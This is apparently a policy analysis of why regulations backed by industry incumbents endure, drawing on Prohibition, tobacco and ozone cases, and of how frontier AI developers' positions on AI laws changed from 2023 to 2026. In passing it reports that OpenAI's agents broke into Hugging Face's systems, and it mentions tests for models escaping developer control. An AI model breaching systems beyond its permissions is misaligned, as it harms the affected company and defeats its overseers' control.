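National Prohibition is an awkward example of incumbent support, because it put the legal incumbents (brewers, distillers and saloon keepers) out of business. It benefited smugglers and illegal sellers, who no longer had any lawful competitors. The ban also had the strongest legal protection an American rule can have. It was in the Constitution, so removing it would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

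Prohibition still lasted less than fourteen years, from January 1920 to December 1933. It did reduce drinking, at least for a while. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70%. Those figures are uncertain because nobody kept sales records of illegal alcohol, so they relied on evidence such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness.

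The smugglers had plenty of money but could hardly lobby Congress openly to keep the law. They could bribe policemen to protect their business, but the corruption gave other people a reason to despise Prohibition. Meanwhile, the law was losing respectable supporters. Women's groups, which politicians had assumed favored Prohibition, began to campaign for repeal. Rich businessmen, including Pierre du Pont of the chemical company, funded another campaign, partly because they hoped liquor taxes would replace income taxes. After 1929, the Depression left the government badly short of revenue, which made a tax on legal beer attractive.

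After national Prohibition was repealed, each state could still ban alcohol. Mississippi did so until 1966, and Willie Morris remembered churches and bootleggers both supporting the ban. Smuggling profits can't explain why the ban lasted three decades longer there than nationally, since smugglers had made money everywhere. A more likely reason is that Mississippi's churches could still win a vote.

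### The 2009 tobacco law

When President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, he described it as a step in a long fight against tobacco companies. A spokesman for Altria, which owns Philip Morris, objected in The Washington Times (2009) that his company had supported the law. R.J. Reynolds, its nearest rival, had opposed it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that power. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014) reports that Philip Morris began to pursue FDA regulation that same year. According to an internal industry memo from February 2000, tobacco should not be treated as a medical product, but "sensible regulation" that respected adults' right to smoke was acceptable.

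Philip Morris told Investor's Business Daily that it wanted to remove uncertainty about future rules. Researchers who went through its internal documents found that the change of position was also part of a wider effort to present the company as socially responsible, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005). Competitors suspected a third motive and complained that the law would help the market leader solidify its position, as Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reports.

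Their suspicion was reasonable. Philip Morris had 50.4% of the American cigarette market at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*, and Reynolds had about 28%. Limits on advertising do less damage to a brand everybody already knows. The law also gave the FDA power over new products, which could slow down Marlboro's challengers. Some people called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Yet Philip Morris still had about half the market in 2018, so the law does not seem to have helped it take many customers from its rivals. The law may have helped it avoid losing some, but we can't tell that from market shares alone.

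The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act is still in force. It banned cigarettes with fruit, sweet and clove flavours but exempted menthol, and it restricted labels such as "light" and "mild". Dr Joel Nitzkin, a critic of the law, told Democracy Now!'s *Up in Smoke* that menthol was exempted because Philip Morris objected that a ban would cost it 28% of its sales. The encyclopaedia article named after the act instead credits the influence of the Congressional Black Caucus. Both explanations could be true. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

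In this case, the largest company got a law it found acceptable. The law restricts how companies design and sell cigarettes but still lets them sell ordinary cigarettes to adults. The e-cigarette market also grew without being covered, since the FDA did not extend its rules to e-cigarettes until 2016.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and nearly a quarter of the world's. CFCs went into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists in California suggested that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and in the meantime lobbied against restrictions.

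CFC producers lost the American spray-can market after the household-products company Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in 1975, other companies followed, and the government then banned most uses in aerosols. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that this left American producers with more factories than they needed, and that the price of CFCs did not rise in real terms for over a decade. When the government proposed further limits in 1980, the CFC producer DuPont helped to organise a trade group to resist them. The pressure then eased, and DuPont stopped funding its research into alternatives. It expected these to cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal.

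In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence the next year and concluded that rising CFC production would deplete ozone significantly. In September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe think commercial motives were important. DuPont was making little money from its main CFCs, and it expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were difficult to manufacture, so only a few large chemical companies could compete. But governments had to create the market for them. DuPont (1986) said publicly that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to develop substitutes, and that with those incentives companies could introduce them in volume in about five years.

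The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required governments to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. It accepted the treaty partly because the alternative was a faster phase-out under American law, and partly because American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

Even then DuPont resisted going further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the scientific evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions" (the letter appears in *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study). Later that month an expert panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and its allies in the trade group felt betrayed. Company officials insisted that they had followed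 the science and had not discussed the financial effects. Smith (1998) found that DuPont gave different explanations to different audiences, which makes its strategy hard to determine.

Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later brought its deadline forward to the end of 1995. DuPont encouraged the earlier deadline because it now had substitutes to sell. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

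DuPont did not control the outcome, though. It had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less harm to ozone. Environmental groups wanted to ban many of these too, and in 1990 Congress limited them over DuPont's objections, with an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Congress also taxed the windfall that producers stood to make as CFCs became scarce. Instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute, electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to make boards that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

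### Why some of the rules survived

| Rule | Durability | Bite | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and trucking controls | Airlines 1938–78, trucking 1935–80; longer for trucking within many states | Strong. Few newcomers could enter, and customers paid more | Reformers in Congress and the agencies ended the controls over the objections of most incumbents |
| New York taxi medallions | In force since 1937 | Strong until about 2014, weak since | No repeal, but ride-hailing companies entered outside the limit |
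| National Prohibition | 1920–33 | Strong at first, then weaker as illegal supply grew | Voters turned against it and the government wanted liquor taxes |
| 2009 tobacco law | In force since 2009 | Moderate. It restricts flavours, labels and advertising, but ordinary and menthol cigarettes remain on sale | Health groups and the largest company both accepted it |
| Montreal Protocol | In force, and much stricter than in 1987 | Very strong. Production has almost ended | Scientific evidence, environmental campaigns and profitable substitutes |

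DuPont could support a ban on one of its best-known products because it expected to make more money from the replacements. Philip Morris had no comparable replacement for Marlboro, and the law it supported left Marlboro on sale. A company with a substitute may still oppose a strict rule, as DuPont did for years after identifying several in the late 1970s. But without one, an incumbent is unlikely to support a rule that stops its main business. A frontier developer is closer to Philip Morris than to DuPont in this respect, because it has no obvious replacement to sell if a law prevents it from training more capable models.

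Competitors that the rule didn't cover hurt taxi owners most, though New York's limit stayed in place. DuPont saw the same kind of danger early and wanted assurances about its European competitors before it supported the treaty.

The tobacco law and the Montreal Protocol also had supporters who cared about the purpose of the rule and did not depend on the industry. Health groups would have wanted cigarette regulation without Philip Morris's support, and environmental groups pushed for limits on HCFCs when DuPont opposed them. Apart from the airlines, the defenders of airline controls were mostly unions and small towns with their own benefits to protect. Prohibition began with a large independent following and was repealed when it lost too much of it. These cases fit Yandle's view that a lasting rule needs both Baptists and bootleggers. They also show that the Baptists can sometimes make a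 rule stricter than the bootleggers want.

A simpler explanation is that the airline, trucking and taxi rules limited competition directly, so a politician who attacked them could promise voters lower prices. Cutting back the tobacco law or the ozone treaty would offer most people much less. If this is the main difference, a law like SB 53 should be more likely to last than a licensing system, which would work more like the old trucking permits. Five cases are too few to tell which explanation matters most, especially as several apply to the same case.

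These cases are also a selected sample. Writers return to airline deregulation because it was a surprise, and to the Montreal Protocol because it worked. They rarely discuss uneventful rules that incumbents kept for decades, or rules that lapsed without a fight. Peltzman's survey has a similar weakness. He looked at industries that the government had deregulated and found that regulation had stopped being profitable in most of them, but he would also have needed to look for industries where the rules stayed after that happened.

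Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead more systematically studied major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012. They estimated how long laws last using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. They reported for LSE (2015) that Congress repeals more when the majority party is ideologically united and has come to power after a long time in the minority. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, the academic version, found that these party factors had the largest effects.

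The study explains repeal by party politics and legislators' preferences, so it does not estimate how much a regulated industry's support helps a law survive. It would also miss rules that agencies relax or that new technology makes irrelevant. And party conflict does not explain everything, since presidents of both parties worked to deregulate airlines and trucking. Still, the results suggest that a federal AI law would be most at risk when a united party that disliked it returned to power after years in opposition. The developers would then have to defend the law against a majority that wanted to repeal it.

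## Which AI laws have the frontier developers supported, and which have they fought?

The frontier developers have been less consistent on AI regulation than Philip Morris was on tobacco regulation. Philip Morris changed its position once, in 2000, and kept the new one until Congress passed a law. OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, warned senators in 2025 against requiring companies to get approval for new models, and called for mandatory national rules in 2026. Anthropic has consistently wanted regulation, though not always the same kind. Other large companies have mostly stayed quiet or opposed the bills that would have affected them most directly.

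### Washington and Brussels in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new federal agency that would license companies working above a certain level of capability and could revoke their licences. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and outside experts would audit the companies. Altman wanted to exempt smaller firms and open-source projects below the threshold.

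Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a similar plan the same month, with licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that ran them. Google disagreed, arguing in a June submission to the Commerce Department that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Congress had no licensing bill before it when Altman spoke, but the European Union was far along with its AI Act. The act puts its heavier duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators had been debating whether to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too, since customers could use them for almost anything.

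Documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests show that OpenAI tried to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), Google and Microsoft had already lobbied along the same lines. They wanted the strictest requirements to fall on companies that chose to use a model for something risky, rather than on the often larger companies that built it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* reports that OpenAI's argument about the high-risk category succeeded.

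OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments, that the draft had changed a good deal since, and that it supported the act's goal. The dates support part of this defence, since OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony. The two positions don't strictly conflict either, because a licensing threshold set well above GPT-3 would not have covered that model.

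But nobody had yet drafted a law to create the agency Altman described, while the European text would apply to products OpenAI already sold. About a week after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. A company's lobbying over a specific draft is usually better evidence of what it will accept than its support for a proposal with no threshold or penalties. By that measure, OpenAI and Microsoft were both less keen on regulation in 2023 than their statements in Washington suggested.

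Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023. He compared near-future AI models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if designed badly. He said new models should have to pass a set of safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and by national security experts in government. He also asked for tighter control of the AI chip supply chain and more money for NIST, because the science of testing models was still at an early stage. Altman had put more emphasis on licences, but requiring models to pass tests before release would work in much the same way.

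The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law that September. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed it at a hearing, but Congress did not turn it into law.

By May 2025 Altman had abandoned the idea of licensing. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Three months later OpenAI (2025) cited his testimony as part of a consistent argument for federal guidelines. OpenAI had always preferred federal rules to state ones, but asking a government for guidelines is very different from asking it to require licences.

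### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, was the first American bill with a real chance of imposing binding safety duties on frontier developers. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down every copy of a model in their control. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. SB 53, a later, milder law, contains no such ban.

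OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should handle the national security risks. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticised any particular provision. That summer OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required companies to mark AI-generated content so that people could identify it.

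Google and Meta also lobbied against SB 1047. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, objected that the bill would make it responsible for what other people did with them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was the best-known supporter among the heads of AI companies. He said the decision was tough but that California should probably pass the bill.

Anthropic took longer to decide. In July it wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, but objected to letting officials enforce particular safety practices before any harm occurred. It also asked the legislature to drop a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators removed the agency and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. On the same day as Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended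 bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Anthropic had helped to weaken it and then gave the weakened version a lukewarm recommendation, so accounts that count the company among the bill's supporters are too simple. Amodei has since acknowledged that he had "mixed feelings" about the bill. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that legislators could easily write requirements that turned out to matter little and missed the largest risks, and would find them hard to change afterwards.

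### SB 53, New York and Illinois

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, a few days before the legislature's final vote. The company said it would have preferred a federal law but thought AI development would go ahead without one.

OpenAI had written to Newsom on 12 August. In its post about the letter, OpenAI did not mention SB 53 by name, but asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it has a safety agreement with a federal body or has signed a comparable framework such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It noted there that it had signed the European code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. On those terms, California would have accepted OpenAI's existing commitments as compliance, and the new law might have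 required nothing more of the company.

The legislature gave OpenAI only a small part of this. SB 53 lets a state office accept an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards bringing state and federal rules together.

A year later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, listed SB 53 among the state laws that the company "has supported" (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). That is true of OpenAI's position after the bill became law, but the company lobbied against the bill while the legislature was considering it.

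Anthropic's account of New York's RAISE Act also omits that the company was not one of the bill's early backers. The act, which also places safety duties on frontier developers, passed the state legislature in June 2025. That month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had no official position on it, but he was concerned that it was too broad and might create risks for smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and by then both Anthropic and OpenAI had expressed support. Amodei later counted RAISE among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, and the company may well have helped towards the end.

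Both companies say they supported Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026. It goes further than the California law by requiring independent auditors to verify some of what developers disclose. OpenAI also backs independent audits in a bill under consideration in Massachusetts.

### OpenAI asks for more

OpenAI asked for more during the summer of 2026. When it announced *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) on 3 June, it called for a federal framework based on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, a stronger CAISI, and preparations across government for the national security and public safety problems that AI might cause.

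In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that OpenAI wanted states to pass matching laws in the meantime. He said these could add up to a national standard that Congress could later adopt, an approach he called "reverse federalism". The laws, he wrote, should all include published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that states that added much more risked "policy creep", and said states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

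OpenAI's support was conditional. It accepted audits, which SB 53 does not require, but wanted other states not to go much further than Illinois had. Lehane wrote that many provisions in recent congressional proposals deserved support, but he did not endorse a particular bill.

OpenAI went beyond that limit in August, when it asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring during training and testing. It also wanted developers to have to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model under development broke through that organisation's security and gained access to its protected systems or confidential data. This duty would have applied to OpenAI itself, whose agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

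On 9 September OpenAI's Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and asked Congress to act before it adjourned for the year. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) describes this as a major push by the company for binding federal law. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, and would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to start-ups and researchers well behind it. Lehane also wrote that the rules should not become a way of regulating open-weight models, and mentioned that OpenAI had signed an open letter in favour of such models.

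Harmonised state laws, he now added, did not have to stay frozen. OpenAI endorsed another four California bills the same day.

| Bill | What it does | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks | Organisations that want approval |
| AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register, and sets rules on their independence and openness | Auditors |
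| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use | Companies that offer the chatbots |
| AB 1864 | Requires screening of gene-synthesis orders under federal standards, to make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the equipment for making it |

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past and had reconsidered after the recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not say which bills, or whether the company had lobbied against any of them.

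All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsement could influence only the governor's decision. According to Reuters, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. Only SB 1119 puts its main duties on companies that sell AI products, and it concerns children's safety rather than frontier risks. SB 813 could lead to stricter oversight of OpenAI later if California or Congress makes assessments compulsory and uses the approved organisations. OpenAI said it would prefer that the federal government require the assessments, but it accepted California's system in the meantime.

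OpenAI's August request to strengthen SB 53 is better evidence of a new position than the endorsements, because the changes would add to OpenAI's own obligations. But OpenAI asked only for monitoring and disclosure measures, not for California to have the power to stop a release.

### Anthropic and the power to stop a model

Amodei did ask for that power, though from the federal government, in his June essay. He wrote that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, had shown that the risks had arrived. His model for regulation was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay, with these main elements:

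- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft, test their own security and report incidents promptly.

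A government agency could do the testing itself, or authorise private organisations to do it and inspect them. Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

They also went beyond what Anthropic had wanted two years earlier. In 2024 it had asked California not to enforce safety practices before harm occurred, and now it wanted a regulator that could act before a model came out. This was closer to Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023 that models should pass tests before release. In his essay, Amodei presents Anthropic's policy as a progression from transparency to binding rules as the evidence grew. That fairly describes the company's record from 2024 onwards but leaves out its stricter proposal from 2023.

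In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though he noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The last step was to attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

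*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, gave the fullest version, outlining a frontier AI law based on five principles. Democrats were by then about to take control of both houses of Congress, after a period in which AI legislation had largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

| Principle | What it would require |
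|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or by organisations it licenses, with power to block training and internal use as well as release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside each frontier company, as bank supervisors do inside banks |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones |
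| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that a model may not pass until its safety and security meet a set standard |

In September, Amodei had suggested that instead of the last of these, governments might limit the computing power companies spend on making models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now preferred thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes about the AI industry, thought that combining these thresholds with the power to block training came close to requiring a licence to train.

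The resemblance is real, though much would depend on the drafting. If companies could go ahead unless the agency objected, the agency would have to find a problem and act in time. If they had to wait for its approval, the system would effectively be licensing. Either version would restrict a developer much more than SB 53 does and would bring Anthropic close to the position Altman took in 2023 and later gave up.

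On preemption, Amodei wrote in the November essay that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could still pass stricter rules on most subjects. In his view, complying with the federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. The blogger thezvi quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI has been less clear about preemption. It wants Congress to build on state laws and says that federal and state efforts should reinforce each other, but its July and September posts do not commit it to letting stricter state laws survive.

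Anthropic opposes some restrictions. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI more capable than humans. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) contrasts their bill with Amodei's essay, in which he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic's public position may also differ from the text its lobbyists hand out. HotAir (2026), a conservative commentary site hostile to the company, published a claim that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The same article quotes Amodei replying to critics that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Both statements could be true if the draft also has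 a revenue threshold or gives smaller developers lighter duties. HotAir does not reproduce the draft, so the claim needs better evidence.

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they also proposed requiring developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

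The thresholds resemble Amodei's fifth principle, but Parekh points out that OpenAI named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Lehane had been more specific in his September post, where he asked governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI therefore agrees that a model should sometimes have to wait, and has at least once asked governments to help decide when. It has not proposed a regulator with the blocking power that Anthropic proposed.

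### Companies that moved less

Meta has been the most consistent opponent of AI laws among the large developers. It fought SB 1047 and then lobbied against SB 53, and it has separately spent money on election campaigns. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it.

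Google signed the code but warned that it and the act could slow AI development in Europe. A few months earlier, it had asked the White House to preempt state laws on frontier models. It campaigned in its own name over SB 1047 but not over SB 53, though trade associations it belongs to opposed SB 53. Its position may have softened in 2026. Lehane mentioned a July paper by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, with ideas for international AI standards, though this does not amount to support for a particular law.

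Microsoft has said much less about frontier safety bills since it proposed licensing in 2023. Even then, it was lobbying for lighter regulation in Brussels, and it took no prominent part in the debates over SB 1047 and SB 53. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google and Meta were urging senators to pass it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban.

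Musk supported SB 1047, but xAI has not consistently supported AI laws. The company signed only the safety and security chapter of the European code and described other parts as harmful to innovation. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI's positions may be compatible, since AB 2013 deals with data transparency rather than catastrophic risk, but the duty it challenged is much lighter than those in SB 1047.

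Nvidia sells the chips most of these companies use to train their models, and also releases its own open-weight models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Parekh describes Huang and Amodei as opponents on China and open-source AI throughout 2026. Amodei wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips, which would reduce what Nvidia can sell.

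All of these companies except Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so signing it doesn't amount to supporting a law. Common Dreams notes that Google, Microsoft and xAI have made their own AI proposals, but finds them less detailed and less explicit about limits than Amodei's.

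### Positions by proposal

"Conditional" means that a company asked for substantial changes, accepted only part of a proposal, or supported its aim but not the means of enforcing it. A dash means that the company had no clear public position in its own name. Trade associations often lobby for their members, so a silent company was not necessarily neutral. The entry for xAI on SB 1047 rests on Musk's personal statement.

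| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing agency, 2023 | Support, dropped by 2025 | Conditional (required tests) | Opposition | — | Support | — | — |
| High-risk status for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Opposition | — | Opposition | — | Opposition | — | — |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Support | Support | Support, with complaints | Opposition | Support | Conditional (one chapter) | — |
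| California SB 1047, 2024 | Opposition | Conditional, then cautious support | Opposition | Opposition | — | Support | — |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Opposition, then support once it was law | Support | — | Opposition | — | — | — |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Support by signing | Early doubts, then support | — | — | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Support | Support | — | — | — | — | — |
| Stricter incident rules in SB 53, August 2026 | Support (its own request) | — | — | — | — | — | — |
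| Four California bills, September 2026 | Support after passage | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Mandatory federal safety rules, 2026 | Support | Support | — | — | — | — | — |
| Government power to block models, 2026 | Conditional (no enforcement specified) | Support (its own proposal) | — | — | — | — | — |

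## What explains the developers' changes of position?

OpenAI has changed direction on regulation twice since 2023, and Anthropic asked for much stricter rules in 2026 than it did in 2024. Whether their support lasts depends partly on why they changed. There are at least five possible explanations, and each should fit a different pattern of when the companies moved, what they asked for and what they were willing to give up.

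| Explanation | When support should rise | What the company should ask for | What it should be willing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a regulatory moat | When cheaper competitors catch up | Low thresholds, with no exemptions for small companies | Only costs that fall harder on its competitors |
| It is sincerely worried about the risks | When models become more capable or evidence of danger grows | Rules that could stop its own models | The cost of serious precautions, even without a law |
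| It will accept federal rules in exchange for relief from state laws | When states pass laws and Congress considers displacing them | One national law in place of many state ones | Less than the state laws would cost |
| It wants to limit the damage from the 2026 incidents | Soon after July 2026 | Rules aimed at whatever just went wrong | Enough to calm regulators and the public |
| It is preparing to sell shares, or responding to public anger | Before a stock-market listing, or as opinion turns against AI | Visible rules that reassure investors and voters | Less than it would lose through distrust |

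### Protection from competitors

A large firm gains little from a rule that exempts its small rivals, so a company that wants regulation to protect it from competitors should oppose such exemptions. OpenAI has consistently asked for them. While OpenAI was opposing SB 53, Lehane (2025) urged Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could bear more easily. A year later, when OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules, Lehane still wanted to exempt start-ups and small developers.

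Kimura's warning about a moat assumed that California would eventually extend OpenAI's proposed requirements to more companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) criticizes the September proposal on similar grounds, arguing that a well-resourced frontier developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would need a new department to comply. Critics close to the White House also think the companies want to protect their dominance, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. These criticisms are much weaker if the law exempts small developers. OpenAI replies that a federal law should avoid "entrenching incumbents", and that public standards would reduce the power of laboratories that now largely set their own rules. Any company could say that, so OpenAI's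 repeated requests to exempt small developers are better evidence of its motives.

But OpenAI may be worried about competition from open-weight models rather than from start-ups. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. Many of these open-weight models come from China, and customers can run them more cheaply on their own machines. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" despite their many users. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it "very suspicious timing" that American companies were asking to slow AI development just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices.

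A threshold based on computing power could spare start-ups and still cover the strongest of these competitors. OpenAI has also asked for measures that would affect Chinese companies more directly. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the full version of OpenAI's June blueprint, calls for stronger export controls on chips and for federal agencies to ban frontier systems from government devices unless they have been through a recognised safety evaluation. American developers that already work with CAISI, the federal testing office, could probably meet that condition more easily than a Chinese company could. Both measures seem more likely to protect OpenAI from competition than anything in SB 53.

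Slowing down is harder to explain as a way of keeping competitors out. If a company with a four-month lead slowed its work by three months while its competitors carried on, its lead would shrink to one month. Amodei's capability thresholds would also stop the leaders first, and the companies behind them could keep improving until they reached the same level. The leaders would gain commercially only if their competitors had to slow down too, or if the leaders mainly wanted to spend less on racing each other. Von Thun's warning against letting the companies form a "safety cartel" fits the second possibility. But he thinks many of the companies' views about safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke also believes they are worried about safety as well as money.

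The timing also weakens Loke's suspicion. Amodei asked the Senate for tighter control of the chip supply chain in July 2023, eighteen months before DeepSeek released R1. Competition from Chinese open-weight models may have given Anthropic another reason for that view, but it probably wasn't the original one.

### Worry about the models

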